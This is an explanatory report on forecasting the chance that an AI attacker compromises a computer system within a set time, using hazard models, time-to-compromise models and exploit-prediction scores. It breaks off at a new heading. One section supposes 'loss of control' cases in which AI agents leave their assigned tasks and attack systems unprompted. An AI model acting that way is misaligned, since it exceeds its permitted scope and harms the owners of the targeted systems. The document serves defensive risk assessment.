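# Estimating the probability that an AI system compromises a given computer system within a set time

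## What does it mean to give the chance that an AI system will compromise a target by a given date?

Security assessment is the practice of judging how well a computer, network or online service would withstand people or programs trying to misuse it. Assessors mostly report a verdict or a grade. For about three decades, some researchers have tried instead to report the probability that an attacker brings about a defined unauthorised result, called a *compromise*, within a stated period. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) took the idea from reliability engineering, where machines were already described by how often they fail, and treated a security breach as the counterpart of a failure. They called the work "somewhat tentative" because several questions about the analogy were still open. One difficulty is that an attacker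 chooses when and how to act, unlike a bearing that wears out.

Attackers compromise a system through its vulnerabilities, which the US standards agency NIST defines in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) as weaknesses in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a weakness, a patch is the maker's fix, and a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a fix available. Shaffer and Voicu (2026) point out in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* that, besides software flaws, much real-world compromise comes through deceptive messages, stolen credentials, faulty configuration and suppliers. When the attacker is an AI system, a forecast has to consider more than the model, so the term *AI attacker* covers the model together with its tools, the software scaffold that runs its commands,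 its computing budget and any human operator.

Take a clinic's patient-records server, reachable from the internet and up to date with its patches. An auditor compares it with a list of required controls and passes it. A forecaster looks at the same machine and puts at about 0.8% the chance that criminals using a particular AI model will gain administrator control of it within the next 30 days. (The clinic and its numbers are illustrative.)

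These two judgements are compatible. But someone who reads only the pass cannot tell whether the auditor was considering a hobbyist or an intelligence service, an afternoon's effort or six months', the next week or the next ten years. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale of attackers from the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A server could deserve its pass against OC1 but have little chance against OC5. Murray and colleagues similarly criticise AI developers' pass/fail capability thresholds for measuring what a model can do without considering who would use it or against what.

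Verdicts are still useful because someone at the clinic has to decide whether or not to run the server, even when the evidence is a matter of degree. NIST lists authorisation to operate among the decisions that a risk assessment supports.

### What the forecaster has to fix

"There is a 0.8% chance that AI hacks the clinic" is too vague to check. To give the number a definite meaning, the forecaster has to specify six things.

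| What to settle | The clinic's server |
|---|---|
| The target and its state | The records server, with all patches current on 1 March and its usual monitoring running |
| The AI attacker | One named model with a command line and scanning tools, a fixed computing budget per attempt, and a moderately skilled operator |
| The event that counts | Administrator control, which an investigator could confirm from the machine |
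| The starting access | The public internet only, with no password and no insider |
| The time window | 30 days from 1 March |
| Whether to assume an attack | No: the figure allows for the possibility that nobody attacks |

The chance of compromise by a given date depends on what counts as compromise. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a register of measurement methods, includes the time until an adversary succeeds and warns that the result varies with the definition of success. In a communication system, success could mean identifying some number of the people a user talks to or taking over a communication path, and these may happen in different months. Discovery is a separate event. In *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), where ERM stands for enterprise risk management, NIST describes a cautious thief who copies a company's confidential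 data without disrupting anything, so the victim may notice nothing until much later. If the clinic dates a compromise from its discovery, its 30-day figure will be too low.

The probability also depends on the state of the target and the access the attacker starts with. An estimate for a server that is online doesn't apply to the same server with no network connection, and an attacker who begins with an employee's password has skipped what may be the hardest step. Because systems change, NIST treats any risk assessment as valid only for a limited time. An estimate made for 1 March is of little use for June if the clinic has installed new software since.

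### Given an attack, or overall

The last row of the table causes the most confusion. In NIST's three-step procedure, an organisation assesses how likely an attack is to begin, then how likely it is to do harm once begun, and then combines the two. The organisation estimates the first likelihood over a specific time frame, such as the next six months or year, based on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets.

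NIST's 2025 publication gives an example involving a health information system. Its analysts believe there is a 70% chance that a certain hacking group will target the system and, based on internal tests and network scans, a 30% chance that the attack would then succeed. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. The 30% is a conditional probability, which applies only if the group attacks. Most tests of AI attackers also produce conditional probabilities, because the tester starts the attack. Quoting such a result as the chance that a real target will be compromised assumes that somebody is certain to attack it.

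NIST's example illustrates the distinction well, but it gives no time window and treats the group's whole campaign as one event that either happens or doesn't. To handle windows of different lengths and attackers who come back, the forecaster needs a way to spread probability over time.

### Survival, hazard and the length of the window

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, supplies one. Let $\tau$ be the time to compromise, counted from the start of the window and treated as a random quantity. The survival function is the probability that the target is still uncompromised at time $t$. A textbook chapter, *Probability Models in Survival Analysis*, writes it for any item with a lifetime as

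$$S(t) = P(\tau \ge t).$$

The survival function, which is the probability that the target has not been compromised by time $t$, starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard rate $h(t)$ is the rate at which compromise occurs at time $t$, given that it has not yet occurred. IEEE's *Hazard Function*, an engineering reference page, defines the hazard rate as the probability density of the failure time divided by the survival function.

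The two determine each other. Over a very short interval $dt$, a target that has lasted until $t$ falls with probability $h(t)\,dt$, so $S(t+dt) = S(t)\,(1 - h(t)\,dt)$. Rearranging gives the differential equation $dS/dt = -h(t)\,S(t)$, which *Attributing Hacks* (2016), a paper that brings hazard models to security, identifies with the equation for nuclear decay. Solving it and subtracting from 1 gives the probability of compromise within a window of length $T$:

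$$P(T) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right).$$

If the hazard is constant, this becomes $P(T) = 1 - e^{-hT}$. A hazard of 0.01 a day adds up to 0.3 over 30 days, which gives a probability of about 26%. The probability is below 30% because the first compromise can happen on day 20, for example, only if the server has survived the first 19 days.

Probabilities therefore do not scale in proportion to time. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of a software flaw with a 0.9 chance of exploitation in 30 days: multiply up to a year and the "probability" is about 11. Their remedy is to turn the probability into a hazard first, with $h = -\ln(1-P)/t$, and then to compute the new window from the hazard. Suppose a forecaster has given the clinic's server a 10% chance of compromise in a year. Then

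$$h = \frac{-\ln(0.9)}{365} \approx 0.000289 \text{ per day}, \qquad P(30) = 1 - e^{-30 \times 0.000289} \approx 0.0086,$$

or about 0.86%. Simple division would have given 0.82%, which is close because the probabilities are small.

The conversion assumes that every day of the year is equally dangerous, which matters much more than the rounding. Shaffer and Voicu argue that the danger from a given software flaw fades as defenders patch and attackers move on. They model this with a Weibull curve, a standard lifetime distribution in which a shape value below 1 means the hazard falls over time. Their fit to a US government catalogue of exploited flaws gives a shape of 0.605. If the clinic's whole 10% came from one newly published flaw with that shape, the chance of compromise would be about 2.3% in the first 30 days and about 0.5% in the last 30. With AI attackers, the opposite pattern is just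 as easy to imagine, because the release of a stronger model could raise the hazard partway through the window.

A constant hazard also implies that every target is eventually compromised, however small the hazard is. *Attributing Hacks* makes this a condition on its hazard functions, and the OECD catalogue calls its time-until-success measure pessimistic because it assumes eventual success. The assumption is almost harmless over 30 days, but it makes little sense over 20 years for the clinic, which will have replaced the server long before then.

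### Attempts times success

So far the hazard is a single number with nothing behind it. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025), a risk analysis for connected and automated vehicles, builds it from two parts: the rate at which attacks arrive, and the probability that an attack succeeds. With a constant attempt rate $\lambda$ and a constant per-attempt success probability $p$, the hazard is $\lambda p$ and

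$$P(T) = 1 - e^{-\lambda p T}.$$

One can reach the same formula by counting. If attempts arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$ (a Poisson process), the number in the window varies, and the target survives $n$ independent attempts with probability $(1-p)^n$. Averaging over all possible $n$ gives

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} e^{-\lambda T}\frac{(\lambda T)^n}{n!}(1-p)^n = e^{-\lambda p T}.$$

Suppose the clinic's server faces 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success. Then $\lambda p$ is 0.1 a year, and the yearly probability is $1 - e^{-0.1}$, about 9.5%. For 30 days it is about 0.82%, the forecaster's figure from the beginning. In NIST's example the overall probability was lower than the conditional probability for a single attempt, but here it is higher because the attempts are repeated. An attacker who nearly always fails can therefore still be a serious threat if trying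 again takes little effort.

The formula depends only on the product, so 200 attempts a year at 0.05% give the same 9.5%. However carefully a laboratory measures $p$, the clinic also needs an estimate of how many attempts to expect. Murray and colleagues break this estimate down into the number of actors who would try this kind of attack and the number of attempts each makes in a year, because AI could affect them separately, by drawing in more attackers and by letting each one work faster.

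The simple multiplication may be unreliable. Attempts may not be independent, since whatever stopped an AI attacker once may stop it every time. The vehicle-risk paper lets $p$ change over time because attackers gain experience and find weaknesses. The two factors also probably move together. NIST describes "threat shifting", in which adversaries respond to a defence by delaying, adding resources, changing method or choosing a less protected target, so a measure that lowers $p$ at the clinic may also lower $\lambda$ there and raise it somewhere else. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of actors who try.

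### Why an interval goes with the number

Even if the forecaster knew that the hazard was exactly 0.1 a year, whether this particular server is compromised this year would still be a matter of chance. Statisticians call that aleatory uncertainty, and no amount of research into the server's hazard removes it. In practice the forecaster doesn't know the hazard either. That is epistemic uncertainty, which better evidence can reduce.

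The difference between a known and an unknown hazard shows up when there are many targets. Suppose 100 such servers are at different clinics, and each faces its own independent attacks. If the hazard is known to be 0.1, nine or ten servers would be compromised in a year on average, and the count would seldom fall outside the range from 4 to 15. If the hazard is instead unknown but the same for all of them, and equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, the average probability hardly changes, at 9.2%. But the number of servers compromised in the year will probably be either about 2 or about 16. The 9% figure alone doesn't show this spread, which would matter a great deal to an insurer covering all the clinics.

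The interval beside an estimate expresses the forecaster's ignorance. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They state that the resulting intervals describe the experts' uncertainty, not chance variation. For the clinic, the forecaster might believe that the server faces between 10 and 40 attempts a year, each with a success probability between 0.1% and 2%. Combining the two low values gives a yearly probability of 1%, and combining the two high values gives 55%. This range somewhat overstates the spread, since both inputs are unlikely to be extreme at once. Murray and colleagues instead use Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values for all the inputs many thousands of times and looking at the spread of results. Even so, with inputs this vague, reporting only "9.5%"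 would suggest too much precision.

A calculation can easily drop part of the uncertainty in its inputs. NIST favours ranges over single figures. In its payroll system example, security leaders put the chance of an attack at 50 to 70%, and a successful attack would cost $1.7 million to $2.4 million. The published range for the expected loss, $1.02 million to $1.44 million, includes the uncertainty about cost but fixes the chance of attack at 60%. Using both ranges would give $0.85 million to $1.68 million. The calculation also omits the chance that an attack succeeds, so it counts every attack as a compromise unless "attacked" already means "successfully attacked".

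### A person's attack or an agent's own

A person may use an AI system to do some or all of the work of an attack, or an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) may attack a system without being instructed to, perhaps while pursuing another task. Murray and colleagues treat these as separate risk domains, calling the first misuse and the second loss of control. They intend their method for both but have tested it mainly on misuse in cyber attacks.

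The same formula covers misuse and loss of control, but its inputs come from different sources. For misuse, the attempt rate depends on how many people want to attack the clinic and how often they try. Forecasters can start from what attackers achieved before they had AI and then estimate the uplift, meaning the change in success, volume or reach that AI brings. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no such baseline. Its attempt rate would depend on how many agents are running with internet access, how often one of them leaves its assigned task, and how often that agent happens to find the clinic's server.

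If the two sources of attack are independent, their hazards add. Suppose criminals contribute a hazard of 0.1 a year and stray agents 0.01. The total is then 0.11, and the yearly probability of compromise is 10.4%. A forecaster who left out the agents would report 9.5%, which answers a narrower question than whether "an AI system" will compromise the target.

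## How has the time needed to break into a system been modelled, and did the models fit real intrusions?

The clinic's hazard rate of 0.1 a year rested on assumed figures. Some researchers have tried to derive a figure from the machine itself, by estimating how long an attacker would need to break in after starting an attack. The best-known model of this kind comes from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) describes the model, which the laboratory's risk analysts built to estimate how much a set of security improvements had reduced the risk to an industrial control system.

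### McQueen's model

The model takes as inputs the number of known flaws in the machine ($V$) and the attacker's skill level, which is novice, beginner, intermediate or expert. It then averages over three situations the attacker might be in.

In the easiest, the attacker already has a working exploit for one of the machine's flaws. McQueen and colleagues put the chance of this at

$$P_1 = 1 - e^{-Vm/k},$$

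where $k$ is the number of flaws in a public database (9,447 at the time) and $m$ is the number of exploits the attacker has ready. A novice has 50, because the free attack toolkit Metasploit then offered 50 that were trivial to use. The figures for the other classes, 150, 250 and 450, are postulated. Breaking in takes one working day on average, whatever the attacker's skill. One source suggested a few days and another about four hours for a pair of amateurs, and the team settled on eight hours "somewhat arbitrarily".

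If no exploit is ready, the attacker picks a known flaw at random and tries to find or write an exploit for it. Each try takes 5.8 days, which was the average gap in a 2004 industry report between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of exploit code. The number of tries depends on the fraction $f$ of flaws that the attacker is able to use. To estimate $f$, an expert on the team examined 20 flaws and judged that a novice could exploit 3 of them, a beginner 6, an intermediate attacker 11 and an expert all 20. When $fV$ is a whole number, the expected number of tries works out at $(V+1)/(fV+1)$, so the expected time is

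$$t_2 = 5.8 \times \frac{V+1}{fV+1} \text{ days}.$$

With probability $u = (1-f)^V$, none of the known flaws is any use to this attacker, who then has to wait for a new one or discover it. New flaws appear every 30.42 days on average, only a fraction $f$ of them are usable, and an exploit still takes 5.8 days:

$$t_3 = \left(\frac{1}{f} - 0.5\right) \times 30.42 + 5.8 \text{ days}.$$

The formula includes the half because an attacker starts, on average, midway between two discoveries. But the team also assumes that discoveries occur at random at a constant average rate, which makes the expected wait for the next one the full 30.42 days whenever the attacker starts. For an expert, dropping the half would raise $t_3$ from 21 days to 36.

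The expected time to compromise is the weighted average

$$T = P_1 \times 1 + (1-P_1)(1-u)\,t_2 + (1-P_1)\,u\,t_3.$$

For an expert attacking a machine with 19 known flaws, the chance of having an exploit ready is about 60%, and $u$ is zero because an expert can use any flaw. So $T$ is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 5.8$, or about 2.9 days.

### Why removing most of the flaws changed so little

*Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) estimates the time needed to compromise a control system before and after security improvements. The system had eight types of machine on one local network, connected to the internet without a firewall. An attacker's most damaging target was the remote terminal units, which operate equipment in the field. A scanner found 154 serious flaws before the improvements and 21 afterwards,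 a reduction of 86%, but the estimated time to compromise rose by only about 3 to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill and aim.

An attacker can choose an easier target than the average machine. In the model, the fastest route always ran through the machine with the most usable flaws, which had 19 before the improvements and still had 11 after them. The expected number of days to compromise that machine was as follows.

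| Attacker | Before (19 known flaws) | After (11 known flaws) | If no flaws were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

Even on that machine, the improvements delayed an expert by less than a day, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw and an expert can use any of them. The improvements also didn't shorten or lengthen the one day the team allowed for reconnaissance, or the time it allowed after the break-in for learning to control the field equipment, which ranged from 2 days for an expert to 90 for a novice. A beginner's total for that attack rose from about 74 days to 76.

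The published "3 to 30%" needs a correction because it matches the reductions in risk, while the times themselves lengthen by about 3 to 41% on the same figures. McQueen and colleagues assume that risk is inversely proportional to time, so they compute the reduction in risk as 1 minus the old time divided by the new. The top of the range comes from the novice, whose figures are also the hardest to reproduce. For 19 and 11 flaws, the printed formula gives about 34 and 51 days instead of 55.5 and 79.1. For the other three classes of attacker, the formula gives results close to the table.

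In these results, 86% fewer flaws does not mean 86% less risk. McQueen and colleagues compare their result with two cruder rules. Counting flaws makes the improvements look very good, while assuming that any remaining flaw lets an attacker in makes them look worthless. Their model's estimate of the benefit falls between the two, and is much closer to the second for a skilled attacker. The table should not be read as a forecast, because McQueen and colleagues say they have not validated the times. They also say that exploits are not spread evenly over flaws, although the formula for $P_1$ assumes they are. The times are measured from when an attacker begins work, so a figure of 2.9 days doesn't measure how likely the clinic is to be attacked this month.

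### From one machine to a network, and some repairs

McQueen and colleagues assumed that the attacker has a complete view of the network after one day of reconnaissance and takes the shortest path. Leversage and Byres (2008), in *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise*, allow for a less direct route. They divide the network into attack zones and describe each zone by the states an attacker can be in there, an approach borrowed from biologists' models of predator behaviour. They then model the attacker's strategies as Markov chains, in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current state.

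A small invented example shows what a chain adds. Suppose that working through the clinic's outer network takes 3 days and succeeds 60% of the time, and that after a failure the attacker starts again. The inner network then takes 5 days. If $M$ is the expected total,

$$M = 3 + 0.4M + 0.6 \times 5,$$

which gives 10 days. Adding up the two stages would give 8, because it ignores the repeats.

Leversage and Byres estimate the time spent in each state with a modified version of McQueen's formula. Their version uses the average number of flaws per machine in a zone and how often administrators review the rules on who may connect to what. The result is a time interval for an attacker of a given skill. They offer it for comparing two defensive measures. This is a more modest use than forecasting, because an error that affects both options equally may not change which is better.

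A second revision, *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018), made all the model's quantities continuous. In the original, the attacker makes a whole number of tries, but the number of usable flaws can be fractional, such as 1.65 for a novice facing 11 flaws. The revision replaces the four classes of attacker skill with a scale described by a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It also uses details from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard way of rating flaws, so that a flaw that is hard to exploit no longer counts the same as an easy one. It estimates separate times for different kinds of harm, such as leaked data and loss of service. Zieger and colleagues claim more realistic predictions than the original, using a national response team's database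 of flaws, but such a database doesn't record how long anyone took to exploit them.

The model's inputs have also become dated. In *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* (2022), Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt refitted the model to 2,740 flaws in industrial equipment. They used a RAND study to replace the 5.8 days for producing an exploit with 6 days for an expert and up to 37 for a novice. They estimated that gaining improper access to an operator's control screen would take an expert 5 days, an intermediate attacker 15, a beginner 97 and a novice 3,594 (almost ten years).

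That spread is hard to take literally, and one of its inputs appears to be reversed. A higher CVSS exploitability score means a flaw is easier to exploit, but Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt assign novices only the flaws with the lowest scores. They had no records of real attack times, so they compared their results with another model's estimates of how often six attacks on power grids succeed. The two models rank the attacks rather differently, with a rank correlation between the published orderings of about 0.43, which could easily arise by chance with only six items.

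### What happened when people measured break-ins

The earliest evidence about the times themselves comes from experiments at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) argue that calendar time is the wrong variable, because time during which nobody attacks does not measure a system's resistance. They proposed measuring effort instead, a combination of the attacker's education, skill, experience, time and money. In their pilot, final-year computing students attacked a working network of 22 Unix workstations. The students had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations, so they started with much more access than the clinic's attackers.

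The larger study, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997), involved 12 pairs of students and 59 breaches. Jonsson and Olovsson divided an attack into a learning phase, a standard phase in which the attacker uses known methods, and an innovative phase that begins when those methods run out. They expected few breaches during the learning and innovative phases. In the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, which a constant hazard rate produces. They concluded that traditional reliability engineering methods might also apply to security.

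The exponential fit is encouraging for anyone who wants to use $P(T) = 1 - e^{-hT}$, but it covers only the phase in which attackers were working through methods that were known to work. Attacks on a well-maintained server would mostly fall in the other two phases, where the expected success rate is low and there is little data. With 59 breaches, we can estimate an average rate to within perhaps 13% if the breaches are independent, but we can't learn much about unusually fast or slow ones.

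Hannes Holm used far more data in a 2014 study of 203,025 malware intrusions on 261,757 computers. He found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, fitted the time between intrusions better than an exponential did. For the time to the first intrusion, a Pareto distribution, whose tail shrinks more slowly than an exponential's, fitted better. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt point out that the analysis did not separate attackers by skill.

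The two findings may be less opposed than they look. Suppose that every computer has a constant hazard $h$, but that $h$ differs from one computer to the next because some users are more careless or some machines are older. If $h$ follows a gamma distribution (a common curve for positive quantities) with shape $a$ and rate $b$, the share of all computers still uncompromised at time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-ht}\,\frac{b^a h^{a-1}e^{-bh}}{\Gamma(a)}\,dh = \left(\frac{b}{b+t}\right)^a.$$

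This is a form of the Pareto distribution. The most exposed computers are compromised early, leaving the safer ones, so the group's hazard declines even though no single computer's does. This may or may not explain Holm's data, but it means that a good Pareto fit across a quarter of a million computers can't show how the hazard of one server changes over time.

Malware alarms also differ from targeted attacks. Much malware spreads indiscriminately and infects whichever computers let it in, whereas an attacker who wants the clinic's records chooses the clinic and keeps trying. Alarms also record only the malware that software detected. Holm's data are therefore better evidence against assuming an exponential distribution by default than for applying a log-normal with his parameters to the clinic's server.

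Holm cites a test closer to targeted attack, which compared 18 estimation models with 34 successful intrusions during a cyber defence exercise. Models based on CVSS data alone did not accurately reflect the time to compromise. The sample is small and an exercise has its own rules, but McQueen's model and its successors needed this kind of comparison.

### How much the shape of the distribution matters

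McQueen's formula gives an average time to compromise. To turn this into the probability of compromise within a set time, a forecaster has to assume a distribution of compromise times, and that choice can change the answer more than any of the inputs discussed so far.

Suppose the forecaster believes there is an even chance that the clinic's server will fall within a year, so that the median time to compromise is 365 days. With an exponential distribution, the chance within 30 days is

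$$1 - 2^{-30/365} \approx 5.5\%.$$

With a log-normal distribution, the spread $\sigma$ of the logarithm has to be chosen as well. For $\sigma = 2$ the chance is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(30/365)}{2}\right) = \Phi(-1.25) \approx 10.6\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. So the 30-day risk nearly doubles, although the two forecasts agree exactly about the year. For $\sigma = 1$ it drops to 0.6%, which means that adopting a log-normal settles rather little until someone has estimated $\sigma$ for the kind of attack in question.

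The difference is larger if the forecaster starts from a mean, as McQueen's model does. With a mean of one year, the exponential gives about an 8% probability of compromise within 30 days. The log-normal with $\sigma = 2$ gives about 40%, because a few extremely long times pull its mean up to more than seven times its median. A report that quotes only the mean time to compromise is therefore consistent with both probabilities.

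McQueen's assumption that risk falls in proportion as the time to compromise rises also depends on the shape of the distribution of those times. It is nearly right for an exponential distribution and a short window. For a log-normal distribution with $\sigma = 1$ and a median of one year, doubling the median would cut the chance of compromise within 30 days to about a ninth, rather than the half that the assumption implies.

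### Where an AI attacker would break the assumptions

McQueen's model assumes human working speed in its one-day break-in, its 5.8 days per exploit and its 30.42 days between new flaws, which reflects how fast people were finding them. The effect of a faster attacker depends on which of these times it shortens. Against the control system's weakest machine, as it was before the improvements, an expert who did everything ten times as fast would need about 7 hours in the model instead of 2.9 days (counting a day as 24 hours, since an AI system can work around the clock). Against a machine with no known flaws, writing exploits ten times as fast would only shorten the expected time from 21 days to about 16, because most of it is spent waiting for a flaw. Finding flaws ten times as fast as well would cut it to about 2 days. For a well-patched target like the clinic's, then, how fast AI systems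 discover new flaws matters much more than how fast they exploit old ones.

The skill classes also fit AI attackers poorly. In McQueen's classes, an attacker with more exploits is also better at adapting them and at using difficult flaws. An AI attacker might know every published exploit and still fail at a step that a moderately skilled person finds easy. Zieger's continuous scale has the same problem because it places each attacker at a single point between weak and strong. It would probably be better to estimate $m$, $f$ and the time per try separately for a particular AI attacker.

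The time-to-compromise models above also assume one attacker at a time. If $n$ attackers work independently and each alone would leave the target uncompromised with probability $S(t)$, the target survives them all with probability $S(t)^n$. Ten independent attackers, each with a median of one year, would raise the chance of compromise within 30 days from 5.5% to about 43% under the exponential distribution, and from 10.6% to about 67% under the log-normal with $\sigma = 2$. But ten copies of one AI model are no more likely to be independent than one attacker's repeated attempts, and if they behaved identically, the last nine would add nothing. The true figure should lie between those for one attacker and ten independent attackers, but none of the time-to-compromise models estimates where.

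Some theoretical work relaxes the assumption. *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems* (Da, Xu and Xu, 2014) models a computer that faces attacks from compromised neighbours and malicious websites at once, and counts it as compromised as soon as one attack is stronger than the matching defence. The attacks depend on shared conditions, such as how many neighbours are already compromised, so they can intensify together, and the times between them need not follow an exponential distribution. Finding realistic values for the strengths and rates is left to other researchers, so the model can show how dependence matters but cannot provide an estimate for the clinic.

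Parallel copies also bring back the problem that the Chalmers group raised in 1993. A person's effort is roughly proportional to calendar time, because one person can only work so many hours in a day. Someone with enough computing power can fit a month of an AI system's effort into an afternoon by running many copies, or spread it over a year to avoid notice. A time to compromise measured in days would then depend as much on the attacker's budget and patience as on the server.

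## How is the chance that a software flaw will be exploited turned into a forecast for one machine?

The time-to-compromise models assume the attacker has already picked the target, and McQueen's version treats known flaws much alike. But attackers ignore most flaws. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a study that found evidence of exploitation for only about 5% of published flaws. A forecaster with a list of the flaws on the clinic's server can therefore improve on a simple count by starting from a separate forecast for each flaw.

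### What EPSS forecasts

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) provides free forecasts of whether software flaws will be exploited. Volunteers at the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) develop it, and the company Empirical Security generates the scores. Every day, EPSS assigns a probability to each entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the standard public catalogue of flaws. According to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this is the probability of observing any attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.

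FIRST's *The EPSS Model* describes how the scores are calculated. The developers gather information about each flaw, such as whether someone has published exploit code for it. Partner companies supply daily records of attacks, collected by decoy machines, network intrusion detectors and monitoring software on customers' computers. The developers then train a machine-learning model to link the information about flaws to the attacks. To test this method, FIRST trains a model on 12 months of data ending two months ago and compares its forecasts with the attacks recorded since then.

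The sensors record attempts, so an attack that fails against a fully patched machine counts as much as one that succeeds. A recorded attempt can therefore fall far short of compromise, which here means administrator control of the clinic's server.

EPSS does not directly use recent attacks on a flaw to score it. FIRST explains that sensors miss many attacks, and that a model with access to recent attacks would learn to give very low scores to every flaw without a recorded one. It advises using EPSS only where there is no evidence of exploitation, and relying on the evidence where there is some.

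### How accurate the scores are

Version 5, released on 15 June 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports both versions' performance on a scale where a perfect ranking of flaws scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.025. On data from May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633.

A common rule is to fix every flaw with a CVSS severity score of 7 or more. In Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, that rule selects 50.7% of all flaws and catches 74.6% of those that attackers try to exploit in the following 30 days. Choosing flaws by their EPSS version 4 score catches about the same share by selecting only 6% of all flaws, and attackers try to exploit nearly half of them.

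Scores can rank flaws well and still be wrong as probabilities. If every score were twice the true probability, the ranking would be the same, but a forecast for the clinic would be about twice as high as it should be. The clinic needs calibrated scores, which means that attackers try to exploit one in ten of the flaws scored 0.1. Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* describes the right check, a plot that groups flaws by their version 4 score and shows the share of each group that attackers went on to exploit. The company says it has refined the calibration for version 5 but gives no figures. Outsiders can't easily repeat the check because FIRST does not release the attack data, partly at the request of the companies that supply it.

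The probabilities also depend on which sensors supply the data. Version 4 added data on malware activity, and Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a post about choosing a cut-off score, gives this as the probable reason the relation between scores and workload shifted. A flaw's score can therefore change even if attackers' use of it has not.

The independent study *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) concludes that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor of exploitation. It examined flaws that a US government agency had listed as exploited. Fewer than 20% of them had ever had an EPSS score above 0.5 before they were listed, and 22.4% had no score by then.

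The missing scores are a limitation, but the low scores don't show that the probabilities are wrong. In October 2023, FIRST counted 3,735 flaws with scores of at least 0.1, and attackers tried to exploit 65% of them within 30 days. Attackers tried to exploit only about 1% of the roughly 135,700 flaws with lower scores, but that was still 1,417 flaws, or 37% of all those with recorded attempts. When so many flaws each have a small chance of being exploited, a large share of the exploited ones will have had low scores, even if the probabilities are well calibrated. The study also measures a different outcome from the one EPSS forecasts. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the date a flaw enters the government list does not show when exploitation began.

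### Known exploited flaws and NIST's metric

That list is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Mell and Spring, a flaw must have evidence of exploitation, a CVE number, a remedy, and relevance to systems used by the US government or critical infrastructure to be included. In December 2024 the catalogue had 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of all published flaws. If one of the clinic's flaws is on the list, an attacker has already used it somewhere, but a flaw that isn't listed may or may not have been exploited.

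Mell and Spring proposed the Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) metric, which NIST published, to estimate how much such lists miss. It gives the probability that someone has already observed exploitation of a flaw, using the EPSS scores the flaw has had in the past. If $s_i$ is the score at the start of the $i$-th 30-day period, then

$$\text{LEV} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i),$$

with the last score scaled down if the last period is shorter. One of their examples is a flaw in a plugin for the website software WordPress. Its score never rose above 0.16 in 20 periods, but the small chances add up to an LEV of 0.70.

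Summing LEV over many flaws gives the expected number of exploited flaws. For the 66,125 flaws published between March 2023 and January 2025, the total is 1,006, or 1.5%. LEV is much less useful for identifying which flaws have been exploited. Even the full set of flaws with an LEV above 0.1 includes no more than 60% of the CISA list. Mell and Spring say LEV's margin of error is unknown because the public data needed to test it don't exist.

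The formula can overestimate the chance of exploitation, although Mell and Spring argue that it gives a lower bound because attackers tend to return to flaws they have used before and EPSS doesn't account for that. Their conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because the formula needs the chance of exploitation in each period given that there was none earlier, whereas an EPSS score is the estimated chance without knowing whether there was any. Suppose attackers use one flaw in ten every month and never use the others, and nothing distinguishes the two groups in advance. A well-calibrated score would then be 0.1 for every flaw in every month. After a year the formula gives $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or 72%, about seven times the 10% of flaws that attackers have exploited. The estimate is too high because the formula treats the months as independent, which Mell and Spring list as a possible source of error.

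To set priorities, Mell and Spring suggest taking the highest of three numbers for each flaw: its EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it is on a known-exploited list. This is reasonable for deciding what to patch, but the result is not the probability that the flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days, because LEV and the list are about past exploitation.

### From "somewhere" to "here"

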